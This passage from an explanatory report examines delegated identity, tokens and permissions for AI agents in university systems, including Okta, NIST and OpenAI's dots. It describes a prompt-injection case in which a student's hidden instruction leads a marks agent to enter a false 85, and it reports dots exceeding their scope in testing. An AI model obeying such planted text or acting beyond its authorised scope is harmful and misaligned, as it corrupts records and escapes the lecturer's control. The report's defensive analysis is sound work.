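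Birmingham is too optimistic in saying that cleaning inputs and outputs can prevent prompt injection, because some attacks will get through, as David C warned. The read-only rule is better protection, since an agent that can't write marks can't enter an 85 even if a student's hidden instruction gets past the filters. The agent could still pass on what it reads.

The rules cover two of the main benefits of delegated access, limits and logs. They don't specify whether the system behind a connection will record the agent and the user separately, and MCP doesn't guarantee separate records. South pointed out that MCP had not fully standardised how a server signs in to the system behind it, so developers often wrote their own solutions. If a server used one shared account for every request, the marks system's log would no longer show even the lecturer's name. Birmingham's announcement describes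 how the university will build connections but doesn't name any that staff already use.

### What companies sell

Large companies have started to build this themselves. According to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, Uber gave its agents cryptographic identities and exchanges tokens at each step, so the record traces each action from the person to the tool. Okta adds that most companies will never have the engineers to do the same. Okta sells identity software and so benefits from this claim, but it is probably true of most universities.

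Okta's alternative is Cross App Access, a protocol it initially led. When an AI tool needs to use a business application, it sends a request to the employer's identity provider, which checks the employer's policy, issues a limited token if the policy allows it, and logs the event. Okta reports that MCP incorporated the protocol in November 2025, and Okta has since announced more than 25 new integrations. The protocol lets the employer decide which agents may connect. Missouri S&T seeks the same control by treating the use of unapproved agents as account sharing.

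In September 2026 Okta and eleven other companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Salesforce, formed the Blueprint Alliance. Campus Technology's *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) explains the problem they want to solve. A company may create an agent in one system, sign it in through another, connect it to data in several more and monitor it from yet another. The alliance's design, which grew out of an earlier Okta framework, covers finding an organisation's agents, limiting what they can do, monitoring them and responding when something goes wrong. The members still have to test whether their products work together. The founding members do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Instructure, whose cooperation a university would need for Canvas.

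OpenAI launched persistent agents called dots on 29 September. Each has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Running on a separate computer doesn't give an agent a separate identity in the marks system. Only the "specialist" dots for organisations have their own identities and credentials. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) reports that these are starting with small pilots, and that OpenAI is working with Microsoft to connect them to its controls for managing agents.

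Dots also show why revoking access may not be enough. If a lecturer disconnects an app, the dot can't collect anything new through that connection, but it keeps what it has already learned. Users can't inspect or edit individual memories, although they can delete the whole dot. Student data could therefore remain in an agent's memory after a university withdraws the agent's access to student records.

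### Standards and actual use

NIST is adapting existing identity standards to agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which left open how an organisation might identify its agents and which standards could help. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would make actions traceable to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority.

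In an August post, NIST said many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. For example, someone who steals a copy of the marks agent's token could use it until it expires, unless the system also requires proof that the sender holds the agent's private key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens, which covers how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026). The agency's work on agents is less advanced. On 27 October it published the second post in a series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

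NIST's project also leaves out many of the agents universities have banned. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. A university could use the results for an agent it runs itself, but they would help less with a copy of OpenClaw a student has installed at home.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the systems that accept tokens naming both a user and an agent, but the available evidence suggests that few organisations use them throughout their systems. In March the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that the identity layer agents rely on was "still maturing in its use and deployment". In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence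 Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Salt Security's findings on tracing agents' actions also suggest limited use. An organisation can buy much of the technology now, but the systems its staff use every day may not support it.

### Mistakes within an agent's permissions

Delegated access would make the eighty marks easier to investigate and correct. If the agent used the wrong column, the university could find every mark it had entered, including any in a colleague's course. The lecturer could no longer blame an agent for a mark entered by hand, as long as agents used only delegated access. But the token would not prevent the error, because it lets the agent enter marks and the marks system can't check whether they are right.

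The token wouldn't stop the student's hidden instruction either, because entering an 85 in the right course before 15:00 meets all the token's conditions. The narrower scope would limit the damage by preventing the agent from opening the lecturer's email or changing another course, but the correctly identified agent would still enter the false mark.

Some of the research systems that Zhou and Zhang review could help. ToolFence checks where important values come from, so it might reject a mark taken from the comments column. SUDP ties the user's approval to an exact description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only that operation. If the lecturer approved a list of eighty marks, the agent could not change one to 85 afterwards. But by then the lecturer has already done the careful part of the job, and a simple upload would work just as well.

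Agents can also lose track of what they are supposed to do. Campus Technology reports that in OpenAI's own testing, dots exceeded their scope more often as other tasks came between the original instruction and the work. A separate identity would help the university identify which agent was responsible, and tight permissions would limit what it could do, but someone would still have to notice the problem and update the instructions.

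None of this applies to an agent that clicks through the page under the lecturer's login. South describes a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, that would let such agents sign their web requests, but the signature identifies the company or platform behind the agent, not what the user has authorised. Another research system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that a browser agent sends, so it could limit an agent on a managed laptop even if the website has no interface for agents. The university would have to install it and specify which of the marks system's requests correspond to actions such as changing a mark. It usually can't install it on a student's own laptop. If a system's supplier hasn't built a separate way for agents to connect, a lecturer who wants an agent's help there still has to let it use their own login.
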